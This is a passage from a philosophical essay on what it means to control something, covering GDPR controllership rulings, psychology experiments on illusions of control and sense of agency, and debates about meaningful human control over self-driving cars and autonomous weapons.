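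The accounting label also assigns a duty, since a company that controls another has to consolidate it. That duty is to give readers information about a group of companies under common direction, so the condition for the label has to stay fairly close to the ability to direct them. Under the standard, if it remains unclear whether an investor has power, the investor does not have control. In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, "controller" is used in a sense that mainly identifies who has to answer to people. The duty there was to protect visitors, which gave the court a reason to extend the label to a party with little actual control.

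There is a good argument for assigning the duty so widely. Woods (2017) reports that the Advocate General, the court's adviser on the case, pointed out that the company would have been the controller if it had built its own website with a similar tool for collecting statistics. It should not escape its obligations by using Facebook instead. The aim is to prevent people from getting rid of a duty by handing over the control that goes with it, so the argument holds even if the company has less control on Facebook than it would have on its own site.

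Too wide a definition can also weaken protection. Another Advocate General, Bobek (2018), in *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW e.V*, considered an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The law firm Dreyfus summarises the concern that responsibility becomes diluted if everyone who makes data processing possible is a controller. Bobek proposed dividing the processing into stages and making the shop responsible only for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, since it had no say in what happened afterwards. The court adopted this limit in 2019.

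A German case tested how little influence is enough to make someone a joint controller. The federal data protection commissioner had ordered the government's press office to stop running its Facebook page, although, as 2B Advice's *Joint responsibility for social media fan page* (2025) notes, Facebook had turned off the visitor statistics in April 2022. In July 2025 an administrative court in Cologne annulled the order. According to the summary in *VG Köln* (2025), the court reasoned that someone who can neither set parameters nor see the statistics is not jointly responsible. The press office could still have closed the page, so on this view being able to close it is not enough to make someone a controller. The commissioner appealed the following month, according to BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025).

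In December 2025 the CJEU applied the label to an online marketplace where a user had posted a harmful advertisement containing someone else's personal data without consent. The legal news site Mondaq explains that the court held the marketplace to be a joint controller of the publication, partly because it decided how advertisements appeared and could exploit them commercially. It therefore needed measures to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them. A marketplace that has no means of doing this has to acquire them, and its lack of means doesn't make the ruling false. In the same way, the man in Anscombe's example has to change what he buys to match his list.

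## A button that does nothing and people's sense of control

In the blog post *Illusions of Control*, the psychologist Don Moore writes that the vast majority of building managers have deactivated the "close door" button in lifts. Passengers still press it, and the doors soon close, as they would have done anyway. A passenger has only the buttons and the doors to go by, and if he concludes that he controls the doors, he is wrong and would mislead anyone he told. Experiments on such mistakes show what cues people use to judge who has control, which is indirect evidence about what the judgements are for.

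### Contingency

An outcome is contingent on an action if the action changes how likely the outcome is. For a button that a person can press or leave alone, psychologists measure contingency by

ΔP = P(outcome | press) − P(outcome | no press)

which is the probability of the outcome when the person presses minus its probability when the person doesn't. Suppose Ruth plays 40 rounds with a button and a light. She presses in 20 rounds, and the light comes on in 15 of them. In the 20 rounds when she leaves the button alone, the light also comes on 15 times. Both probabilities are 75 per cent, so ΔP = 0 and the button does nothing.

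If Ruth presses in 32 of the 40 rounds, she can expect the light to come on 24 times after a press and 6 times without one. ΔP is still zero, because 24/32 and 6/8 are both 75 per cent. But she has seen the light follow a press four times as often as she has seen it come on by itself.

Suppose Ruth wants the light on in half of the rounds and off in the other half, and presses only when she wants it on. Her chance of success is P(light | press) when she wants it on and 1 − P(light | no press) when she wants it off, which averages to (1 + ΔP)/2. If ΔP = 0, she gets what she wants half the time, the same as if she pressed at random. If ΔP = 0.6, she gets it 80 per cent of the time. So for a choice between two outcomes, ΔP measures what a hearer wants to know on the functional account. But if Ruth only ever wants the light on, she gets it in three rounds out of four, and she may never find out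 that someone who wanted it off would usually fail.

Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, compared ΔP with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 46 graduates who worked for a telephone company sat in pairs. One person pressed buttons while the other watched a copy of the display. On each of 60 trials, the active person chose between two buttons, so ΔP was the difference between the buttons in the probability of an outcome. In ten of the pairs, the aim was to light the word "score" as often as possible. After each of five problems, both people rated the active person's control from 0 to 100. Jenkins and Ward had told them that control meant being able to produce either outcome, and that the right answer might be zero.

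| Chance of a score with one button | With the other button | ΔP | Median rating by the people pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

The highest rating was for a pair of buttons that made no difference but were usually followed by a score. Spectators rated the same problem even higher, at 80, so people's vanity about their own powers can't be the whole explanation. Ten people is a small group, but the pattern was similar in the other 13 pairs. Across the experiment, ratings had a 0.70 correlation with the number of successes. After Jenkins and Ward controlled for that number, ratings had almost no correlation with the actual contingency.

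In those other 13 pairs, the active person announced before each trial whether they were aiming for a circle or a square. In one problem, the same shape appeared in 52 of the 60 trials whatever anyone pressed. People adjusted their goals to match, aiming for that shape about 43 times. They succeeded 39 times on average and gave their control a median rating of 55.

Jenkins and Ward wondered whether people took "control" to mean getting what they wanted rather than being able to change what they got. In a second experiment, 32 students rated their control and estimated how much they could change the outcomes, for instance by saying how often they could produce one outcome in another 60 trials, and then how often they could produce the other. The estimates were erratic and matched neither the ratings nor the actual contingency. In a third experiment, 24 students first worked through one example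 of strong control and one of no control, with the correct ratings in front of them. Their later judgements were no more accurate.

The 102 participants in the three experiments also judged how much control someone had if they made the same response on every trial and always got the same outcome. Forty-nine said this person had complete control, 15 said medium control, 8 said none and 30 were uncertain. Uncertainty is the right answer, because nobody has seen what a different response would do. An observer who saw the learner in the dual-control car turn right every time she tried, but never saw her try to turn left, might also say she had complete control.

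Later experiments have shown people to be better judges of control. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* cites evidence that ratings of control respond to subtle changes in ΔP and that people tend to recognise whether their actions have any effect. When ΔP is zero, however, they still give higher ratings if the outcome occurs 75 per cent of the time than if it is rare. According to *Judging Response-Outcome Relations*, Allan and Jenkins found in 1980 that this bias was smaller, but still present, when people had a single button to press or leave alone.

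### Chosen lottery tickets

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective probability warrants. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident about a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice or familiar materials. In the best-known study, an experimenter sold one-dollar lottery tickets at workplaces. Some buyers chose their own ticket, and others took the one they were handed. Before the draw, the experimenter asked the buyers what they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. In another of Langer's studies, in which one ticket out of 26 would win, familiar markings on the tickets also encouraged the illusion (described in Chodzyńska, 2020).

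People may ask a high price for a ticket for reasons other than expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their tickets may just have liked them more. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win.

Another problem arises if some people think certain tickets are luckier. Suppose 30 out of 90 people believe the middle of three tickets is most likely to win. If all 90 choose their own tickets, those 30 will take the middle one and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about ten of the 30 will get it. The choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing has not changed what anyone believes.

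Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people chose or were given a number from one to six and decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. In another, people rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale, and the averages were 5.49 with a choice and 5.45 without. Across the experiments, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they preferred unless it actually improved their chances. When choice seemed to make people feel more likely to succeed without improving their chances, the cause was beliefs they already had about the options. In 1995, Kühberger and colleagues had tried to replicate Langer's findings in four experiments, which *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites as a reason to doubt that the effect is robust.

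The evidence that people overrate their control after frequent success is therefore better than the evidence that they do so after an empty choice. Thompson (1999), in a journal article also called *Illusions of Control*, offers an explanation that fits the effect of frequent success, in which people use a "control heuristic". They judge their control by whether they intended the outcome and whether they see a connection between it and what they did. When Ruth presses the button because she wants the light on, and it comes on, she has both signs of control. The heuristic includes her goal and whether the outcome matched it, but not what would have happened if she had wanted the light off.

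People may also misjudge control without any tendency to flatter themselves. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) argues that their estimates are just imperfect. In an experiment described in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), people's clicks worked 0, 15, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. People overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot, as they would if they were unsure and hedged towards the middle. For example, if every estimate fell halfway between the truth and 50, people with no control would answer 25 and people with complete control would answer 75. An experiment that tests only buttons that do nothing can therefore detect only overestimates.

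Other papers by Gino have faced allegations of data manipulation, so her work should be read with some caution. Many Co-Authors, a project on the papers Gino wrote with others, has a page about who collected the data for this one. But in a separate study that included clinically depressed patients, Cobbs also found that people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. All the groups seemed to base their estimates on how often they got the result.

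### Depression and the green light

Cobbs's study included the patients because of a famous claim about depression. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments with 288 students, half of whom were depressed. On each trial a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or did not. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a light they could not influence if it came on often or if they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when they did have some but disliked the outcome. The depressed students were surprisingly accurate throughout. Psychologists came to use the name depressive realism for the theory that depressed people see their own limits more clearly.

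One explanation is that depressed people press less. If Ruth presses in only 8 of her 40 rounds, she can expect the light to follow a press 6 times instead of 24, so fewer coincidences can mislead her. *Illusions of causality* connects this with the passivity that often comes with depression. If so, the depressed students did not reason better about the button.

Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found that the groups differed only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains why the gaps might matter. Nobody presses during a gap and the light never comes on, so each gap is another experience of not pressing and getting no light. Suppose Ruth counts 40 such moments along with her 20 rounds of not pressing. The light then came on in 15 of 60 cases without a press, or 25 per cent, and ΔP rises from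 zero to 0.5. By that count, the students who claimed some control were right. But the count is questionable, because the students could not press during the gaps and so learned nothing there about what pressing does.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested the theory again with 246 online workers and 134 students. Online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, but the students' symptoms did not predict any particular bias. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, it is debatable whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 study. Cobbs's patients were also no more accurate than anyone else, so depressive realism now looks doubtful at best.

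### Steering with unnoticed help

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling events through one's own behaviour the "sense of agency". On the standard explanation, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what the person perceives. A close match produces the feeling, and a mismatch weakens it. A machine that didn't respond to many of a person's commands should therefore make the person feel less in control.

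In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square on a screen. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. It ignored 31.5 per cent of commands at the shortest delay and 50.4 per cent at the longest. After each trial, the students rated how much control they felt they had over the dot.

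With delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, the students got the dot into the square faster with the computer's help and also felt more in control. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no difference to either. Only one student noticed that the dot was not responding to commands. Success was not the only influence on how much control the students felt. They rated their control lower with a 400-millisecond delay and help than with a 100-millisecond delay and no help, although they performed about as well.

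These ratings may not be mistakes. The students had less control over the dot's direction from moment to moment, but they could get it into the square more reliably, which was their goal. If a student had wanted the dot in another corner, the computer would have got in the way. Nobody gave them such a goal, so they had no chance to notice that they could steer the dot to fewer places.

Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, studied the same question in a driving simulator. Nineteen men drove at about 60 km/h until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed down. In half of the trials, the simulator began braking for them after 100 milliseconds, which they didn't know it could do. Drivers usually take about 700 milliseconds to react, and a car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in the extra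 600 milliseconds. With help, the drivers kept a steadier speed afterwards and rated their own driving more highly. They felt equally in control of the speed with and without help, though an experiment with only 19 drivers could have missed a modest drop in their sense of control.

In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues (2021) increased people's feeling of control over a movement while the movement itself got worse. Fifteen people in virtual reality headsets traced a circle with one hand, which appeared as a ball. In some trials the headset showed the ball halfway between the hand and the nearest point on the circle, so a hand 4 centimetres off course looked only 2 centimetres off. People felt more control over the ball in these trials even though their hands strayed further from the circle, so the feeling was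 a poor guide to how well they steered their hands. The result was similar when 14 of them returned to trace a figure of eight with a one-kilogram weight on their wrist.

Help from a machine can weaken people's sense of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes a flight simulator study by Bruno Berberian and colleagues in which people's sense of agency fell as automation increased. David Coyle and colleagues had a computer help people move a mouse pointer to a target. According to *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a little help left the sense of agency intact, but more help reduced it. Coyle's team measured how long people thought had passed between their click and a tone, rather than asking for ratings, because people tend to underestimate this interval when they feel that they caused the sound.

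The studies differ in what the machine took over. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that Berberian's simulator first took over choosing the aircraft's new heading, then entering it, and finally the whole task. Wen's drivers wanted to slow down, and the simulator slowed them down sooner. People seem to keep the feeling of control when a machine carries out what they are already trying to do, and to lose it when the machine decides for them. That would make sense if the feeling concerned whose goals the outcome serves. Tiebosch thinks the findings support the theory that people have meaningful control over an automated system if it responds to their reasons. The support is weak, because Aoyagi's participants felt more in control while their actual performance fell.

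### A nurse, a machine and a preventable death

Ratings of the feeling of control don't measure blame, the other candidate function of ascribing control. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two online experiments, with 780 participants, about whom people hold responsible when an automated system fails. Participants read about an AI system that sorted hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gave a low priority to one patient, who died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

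In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to approve each decision (a human "in the loop"), stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop") or had no part in decisions once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions but differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed by at least 0.73 standard deviations when the nurse was out of the loop. Ratings of the AI system stayed about the same in all three versions.

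Regulators and scholars care a great deal about whether a human is in the loop or on the loop, but the participants hardly distinguished the two. This fits the functional account, since the nurse could have stopped the mistake in both versions, much as Frankfurt's coasting driver could have braked. It fits the blame account equally well, because being able to stop the mistake gave the nurse a fair opportunity to avoid blame.

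The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system responded to the reasons the people involved would think decisive, and whether someone understood it well enough to answer for it. This made no significant difference to ratings of the nurse or the AI system. It did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board, but accounted for only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation, respectively. People apparently hold designers and managers more responsible for a badly designed system without holding the person using it any less responsible.

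The experiments show how blame varies with the arrangements for oversight, but participants rated responsibility, not control, so the results don't show that people would use the word "control" to assign blame.

### Whether mistakes count against the functional account

People often misjudge control, but this need not refute the view that ascribing control serves to indicate an ability. People also mistake confident speakers for knowledgeable ones, and this doesn't refute Craig's account of knowledge. Success may be a sign of control, just as being at the top of a tree is a sign that someone is a good informant about tigers.

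Success is often a good sign of control. Jenkins and Ward note that chairs seldom move unless someone pushes them, and lights seldom come on until someone flips a switch. In such cases P(outcome | no press) is zero, so ΔP equals the success rate, and a person who judges control by success is right. The rule fails with lift doors and laboratory lights because the doors can close and the lights can come on without a press. Gossner and Steiner (2018) show mathematically that when people cannot avoid misperceiving things, their best strategy can include an illusion of control. A biased way of judging may therefore serve people well overall.

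The account can tolerate only so much error. If people gave the same ratings to the keeper of the sluice gate and to a bystander who liked where the gate was, the farmer would learn nothing from them. But ratings do respond to contingency in many experiments, and Klusowski's participants mostly did not treat an empty choice as an advantage. It is harder to explain why Jenkins and Ward's students gave ratings of control that were unrelated to their own estimates of what they could change. A defender of the account can reply that those estimates were no better than guesses, and that the students had to state the definition of control correctly before they began. They seem to have understood the definition but failed to apply it.

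The feeling of control may also have its own function. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that altered feedback might encourage people with impaired movement to keep practising, so an exaggerated sense of control could be useful to a patient. It would be much less useful to a physiotherapist who asked the patient whether they could carry a full cup across the room.

None of these experiments gave participants a listener who would rely on what they said. Researchers could tell people about the driving lesson, then ask some to advise the friend who wants to go left and others to advise the neighbour with the wet clothes. Both groups would also say who controlled the car. It would support the functional account if both groups named the instructor, and count against it if both named the learner. If the friend's advisers named the instructor and the neighbour's advisers named the learner, people would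 seem to use the word "control" for both purposes.

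## A driverless car under human control

Leila gets into a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, tells it to take her home and opens a book. The car chooses the lane, the speed and when to turn. Leila cannot take over, as the instructor in the dual-control car could have, or brake, as Frankfurt's coasting driver could have. But the car is going where she wants, and it would have gone somewhere else if she had given it another address.

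### More automation, less control?

The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* argues that more automation need not mean less human control. It notes that discussions of automation have assumed otherwise for four decades, but that people can often choose how much help they want, for instance by deciding whether to let a car park itself.

On the functional account, automation can even add to a person's control. If Leila cannot drive, the car lets her reach hundreds of addresses that she could not have reached alone at night. She cannot choose which lane it uses, but few people who deal with her will care. More automation does mean less control over the details of the driving, and this becomes important when one of those details kills someone.

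On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on the autopilot of his Tesla on a road in Florida. Ten seconds later, a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road in front of him, and the car went under the trailer at full speed, killing him. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* uses his death to ask how realistic it is to hold the human driver responsible in every case. Banner had a steering wheel and a brake, which a person in a driverless car may not have.

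Suppose Leila's car kills a cyclist and she could not have stopped it. The engineers may not have been able to foresee what the car would do, and a car seems the wrong kind of thing to blame. If the death nevertheless calls for blame, there is a responsibility gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent such gaps without making machines less autonomous. They argue that a machine can be under human control even when it acts without human intervention, as long as control means something other than intervening.

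### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Wood (2026) credits it to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who was urging the British government to regulate such weapons. Article 36 (2016) later explained that "meaningful" stands for a threshold. The group held that a weapon operating without any human control is unacceptable, and that it is not enough for a person to press a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. It deliberately left open how much more control is necessary.

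Giving Leila a button to press at every junction would therefore achieve little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone "in the loop" may lack the information or options to affect what matters, be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do. Making such a person legally responsible would be unfair and might be hard for courts to enforce.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from guidance control, the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza think blame requires. They count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons. They explain this responsiveness using the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

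In one example, someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to make coffee. When they come back, the television shows Federer serving for the match, so they turn it off and conclude that he has won. He does win this year's final, but rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won. The viewer has a true belief and good grounds for it, but does not know that Federer won, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost this year.

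Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition has two parts. The machine must track the relevant facts, so Leila's car must register a child in the road if and only if there is one. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so that its behavior would change if those reasons did. In 2016 a car driving itself misidentified a large white truck as part of the sky, and its driver died in the crash. Because the car failed to track the truck, it could not respond to anyone's reason to brake. How reliable the tracking must be depends on the purpose, but it need not be perfect. The number of layers of software between the person and the result does not matter.

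The two parts have opposite directions of fit, since the car's information has to match the road, while its behaviour has to match people's reasons. The second part resembles the functional account but concerns moral reasons rather than goals in general.

The tracing condition requires that people can always trace what the machine does back to at least one human involved in designing or using it. Veluwenkamp (2022) divides this into three requirements. Such a person must exist, have the mental and physical capacities for their role, and be sufficiently aware of that role and of their own responsibility. Leila might fail the third requirement if she doesn't know that the car brakes badly on ice. An engineer who worked on the brakes might meet all three.

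Tracking and tracing can therefore lead to different people. The car follows Leila's reasons when it chooses a destination, but only the engineer understands it well enough to answer for a skid. The original tracing condition requires only at least one suitable human. Under Veluwenkamp's later definition, which van de Poel quotes, an agent has meaningful human control over a system if and only if the system tracks that agent's reasons and that agent also meets the tracing condition. If the car does not track the engineer's reasons, neither the engineer nor Leila has meaningful human control by that definition. On the functional account, it still makes sense for someone who wants a lift to approach Leila and for someone who wants better brakes to approach the engineer.

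### A closed road after the junction

People usually have several reasons for one action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a scale from "proximal" (immediate) to "distal" (distant). A car may steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She may be leaving the motorway to get home, going home to be in bed early, and going to bed early to do well at work the next day. Veluwenkamp notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, but that more proximal reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action.

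These reasons can conflict. Suppose Leila tells the car to turn right at the next junction because the river road is normally the quickest way home. That road takes 10 minutes, and the ring road, straight ahead, takes 15. But the car has just received a report that an accident on the river road will add 40 minutes. If the car turns right, it follows her immediate intention but defeats her plan to be home early. If it goes straight on, it ignores an instruction she has just given.

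The car could tell Leila about the accident and ask what she wants. At 50 km/h, a car 100 metres from the junction will reach it in about seven seconds, which may be enough time for a short answer. If she doesn't answer, the car needs a rule, which the scale alone does not provide. Always preferring the distant reason would be dangerous, because a car with data showing that she wanted to do well at work might take her to the office instead.

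Veluwenkamp approaches the conflict through a different distinction, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, such as Leila's belief that the river road is quick together with her desire to be home. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and on the dominant view it is a fact, such as the accident. Both kinds occur all along the scale. Leila could also be wrong about her distant reasons, for example if her morning meeting has moved to the afternoon and she doesn't need an early night.

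Engineers and philosophers had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on concern them. Manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires, but others excuse them because they fail to recognise good reasons to act differently. A car that tracks normative reasons should drive straight past the junction, since the river road will not get Leila home early.

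The functional account gives the same answer if Leila's goal is to be home early, but the two accounts can differ. Suppose a walk would do Leila good, but she does not want to take one. A car that tracked all her normative reasons might drop her off a mile from her house. Her husband, who is waiting with dinner and has heard that Leila controls the car, would expect it to bring her to the door. One could reply that Leila's wish to be driven home itself gives her a reason. That reply works for the walk, but in some cases the other reasons will be stronger than her wish.

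In one such case, a bank robber orders the car to drive away from the police. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control does not in itself protect against evil controllers. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* also reports that a system under such control can still produce results that society finds morally unacceptable. But if the car tracks the normative reasons that apply to the robber, it will presumably stay where it is. That may be a good way to design a car, but it is an odd way to give the robber control of it. A witness who told the police that the robber controlled the car would mislead them, because they would expect it to have driven away.

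Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a fact that gives one person a reason gives everyone the same reason. On Veluwenkamp's interpretation, a car that stops for a cyclist would then track Leila's reasons no more than a stranger's, and tracking could not help settle who is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracking can play an important part in attributing responsibility only if the framework includes agent-relative reasons, which belong to some people and not others. Leila's promise to collect her daughter from school might give her such a reason. The functional account avoids this difficulty because goals belong to particular people.

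### When the car happens to do what Leila wants

Suppose the car cannot receive instructions. Its manufacturer has programmed it to leave the station at six and drive to the street where Leila happens to live. She wants to go home and the car takes her there, but it would have taken her home even if she had wanted to visit her sister. The car fails the tracking condition for the same reason that the tennis viewer lacks knowledge. Leila also has no control on the functional account, because her sister would gain nothing by inviting her.

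A coincidence like this is easy to detect once Leila changes her mind. It is harder to detect if her wishes and the car's behaviour have a common cause. Suppose another car drives to the beach on sunny days and to her house on cloudy ones, whatever she says. Leila likes going to the beach when it is sunny. Her wishes over 100 days are as follows.

| Weather | Days she wants the beach | Days she wants to go home | Where the car goes |
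|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 54 | 6 | Beach |
| Cloudy | 4 | 36 | Home |

The car goes to the beach on sunny days and home on cloudy days, whatever she wants. It still does what she wants on 90 days out of 100. It goes to the beach on 54 of the 58 days when she wants the beach (93 per cent) and on 6 of the 42 days when she wants to go home (14 per cent). ΔP, the measure psychologists use for contingency, is therefore about 0.79, which looks like a lot of control, but it is zero when calculated for sunny days or cloudy days alone.

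Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say at one point that the machine's behaviour should "covary" with a human agent's moral reasons, and the beach car's behaviour does covary with what Leila wants. Their fuller statement rules the car out, because it asks what the machine would do if the reasons were different. To answer that, we should suppose that Leila's wishes change while the weather stays the same. Her husband needs the same answer when he rings on a sunny day to ask her to come home.

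A car that learned her habits would be a less clear case. It might take her to the swimming pool on Tuesdays without being told, because she has usually wanted to go there. When she does want to swim, the match between its destination and her wishes is no accident. But if she wanted to see a film one Tuesday, it would still head for the pool. She has control over where she goes that evening only if she can correct the car.

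### Control without direct intervention

In "Responsibly Engineering 'Control'", Köhler, Mecacci and Veluwenkamp ask whether the concept of control keeps its main functions if it no longer includes direct causal intervention. (Köhler's Frankfurt School staff page lists the article as forthcoming in *American Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025.) The question fits Leila's car because she cannot intervene in how it drives.

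In a separate case study, which van de Poel summarises, Veluwenkamp lists the functions of control for self-driving cars. They are to reduce the risk to which people expose others and to allow responsibility to be attributed appropriately. According to Veluwenkamp, the dominant conception of control is operational control, which an agent has over an outcome if and only if the agent is, or has been, able to influence it causally. Veluwenkamp argues that cars designed for operational control do not serve these functions well enough, and proposes meaningful human control instead.

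Operational control is a very weak condition. It would apply to the children who throw stones at the sluice gate. It also applies to Leila, since she influenced the journey by giving an address. Removing direct intervention from the concept of control therefore removes the requirement that a person can step in while the machine is working, but not all causation.

Stepping in may not reduce the risk. Suppose a car like Leila's meets 1,000 dangerous situations and handles 990 of them safely by itself, so there are 10 crashes. If the car had a steering wheel, Leila might look up from her book in time to prevent 5 of those crashes, but grab the wheel in alarm and cause a crash in 20 situations the car would have handled safely. There would then be 25 crashes. With these figures, the car without a wheel serves the first function better. An alert professional driver might do better than Leila,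 so the result depends on who steps in and how much warning they get.

A low number of crashes is poor evidence that anyone has control. The car programmed to drive to Leila's street might be just as safe, even though she does not control where it goes. Reducing risk can still be a reason to build cars that respond to people's reasons, since not wanting to kill anybody is one of those reasons.

Removing intervention seems to do little harm to the second function if somebody else meets the tracing condition. An engineer who knew about the weak brakes and released the car anyway would be to blame for the skid, even though the engineer was asleep when it happened. The experiments on automated hospital triage suggest that people shift some responsibility to designers and managers when the person using a system has no part in its decisions. What tracing achieves is less clear when everyone has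 been careful. It can identify someone who understood the car and accepted a role, but this person may have done nothing to deserve blame.

On the functional account, Leila's control depends on what she can still bring about. She can choose among many destinations and has a high chance of reaching the one she picks. If she can give the car a new address on the way, a friend can ring her and ask to meet somewhere else. Otherwise, she controls the destination only until the journey begins. Control over the destination therefore doesn't require direct intervention, but it does require some way of changing the goal whenever a hearer might want it changed.

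### Limits set before the journey

Wood goes further and defends machines that nobody can redirect or stop after launch, which military writers call "off-the-loop" systems. Some critics require that a person oversee an autonomous weapon while it operates. Wood replies that this requirement amounts to a ban, since no fully autonomous weapon could meet it, and that people can instead exercise control beforehand by limiting what the machine may do and tying each use to a particular human decision.

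Leila might tell her car to avoid motorways, stay below 50 km/h and ignore her instructions when a road is closed. The last rule would settle the conflict at the junction, because she would have chosen it herself. Unlike a thrown paper dart, the car corrects for what it meets on the way and keeps within her limits. But those limits help only with situations that she or the engineers anticipated. If she hears halfway home that her daughter has had an accident, a car that accepts no new instructions will still take her home, though her daughter isn't there.

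Wood accepts that such systems are "utterly outside of human control" while they operate, but holds that the limits still give people control over them. Specifying when a person has control, and over what, resolves the apparent contradiction. Leila can rule out the motorway before she leaves, so a nervous relative would need to ask her then. Once the car is moving, the relative can no longer get the route changed, but it is still true that Leila controlled it, which matters to anyone who wants to hold her to account.

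Wood also argues against the tracking condition. In the main example, Wood sets an office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason. In a more elaborate version, the thermostat uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to Wood. On the day of the meeting, Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. It fails to track Wood's moral reasons, but Wood says it is still under meaningful human control and that the person who forgot about the colleague is at fault.

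This is convincing as a point about control. The shivering colleague should ask Wood to change the setting, and telling the colleague that nobody controls the temperature would not help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that we have to work out case by case which reasons a system should track. Perhaps an office thermostat has to respond only to its user's preferred temperature. That answer saves the condition by letting people choose the relevant reasons to suit the verdict, much as Frost suspected that Shepherd's choice of circumstances depended on already knowing which successes were flukes.

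Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A car that takes Leila to an address she has chosen extends her will. If she tells it to pick somewhere nice for dinner, she seems to offload the decision. Previous experiments suggested that people tend to lose their feeling of control when a machine makes such choices. But as long as Leila can reject the restaurant and name another, her friends can still rely on her to get them to the one they prefer.

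### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

One argument for meaningful human control has been that it prevents responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no such gaps. If Leila's car hits the cyclist after everyone has taken proper care, the death is an accident, and blame is not fitting. If someone was careless, blame is fitting but may be indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but could have avoided the crash by not drinking. Similarly, a manufacturer could have tested the car properly months before the crash.

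Wanting to blame someone when nobody has been careless does not show that anyone is to blame, since people also look for culprits after a flood. A more serious objection is that a human driver who failed to notice the cyclist would often have been to blame for carelessness, whereas when a driverless car makes the same mistake, there may be nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this and still deny that it creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that the debate about responsibility gaps largely follows older debates about responsibility, so driverless cars are unlikely to settle it.

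Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about a danger that they called a control gap in an earlier article, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023). A control gap exists when a machine's causal control falls short of the guidance control it should emulate. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may run after it. If Leila's car controls its own speed but does not slow down for the ball, it has a control gap even if no child appears.

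The later article lists meaningful human control as one of four ways to close such gaps, along with turning machines into moral agents, safety engineering, and social control. Limiting the car to 20 km/h near playgrounds would leave more time to stop for the child, even though the car would be no better at understanding the ball.

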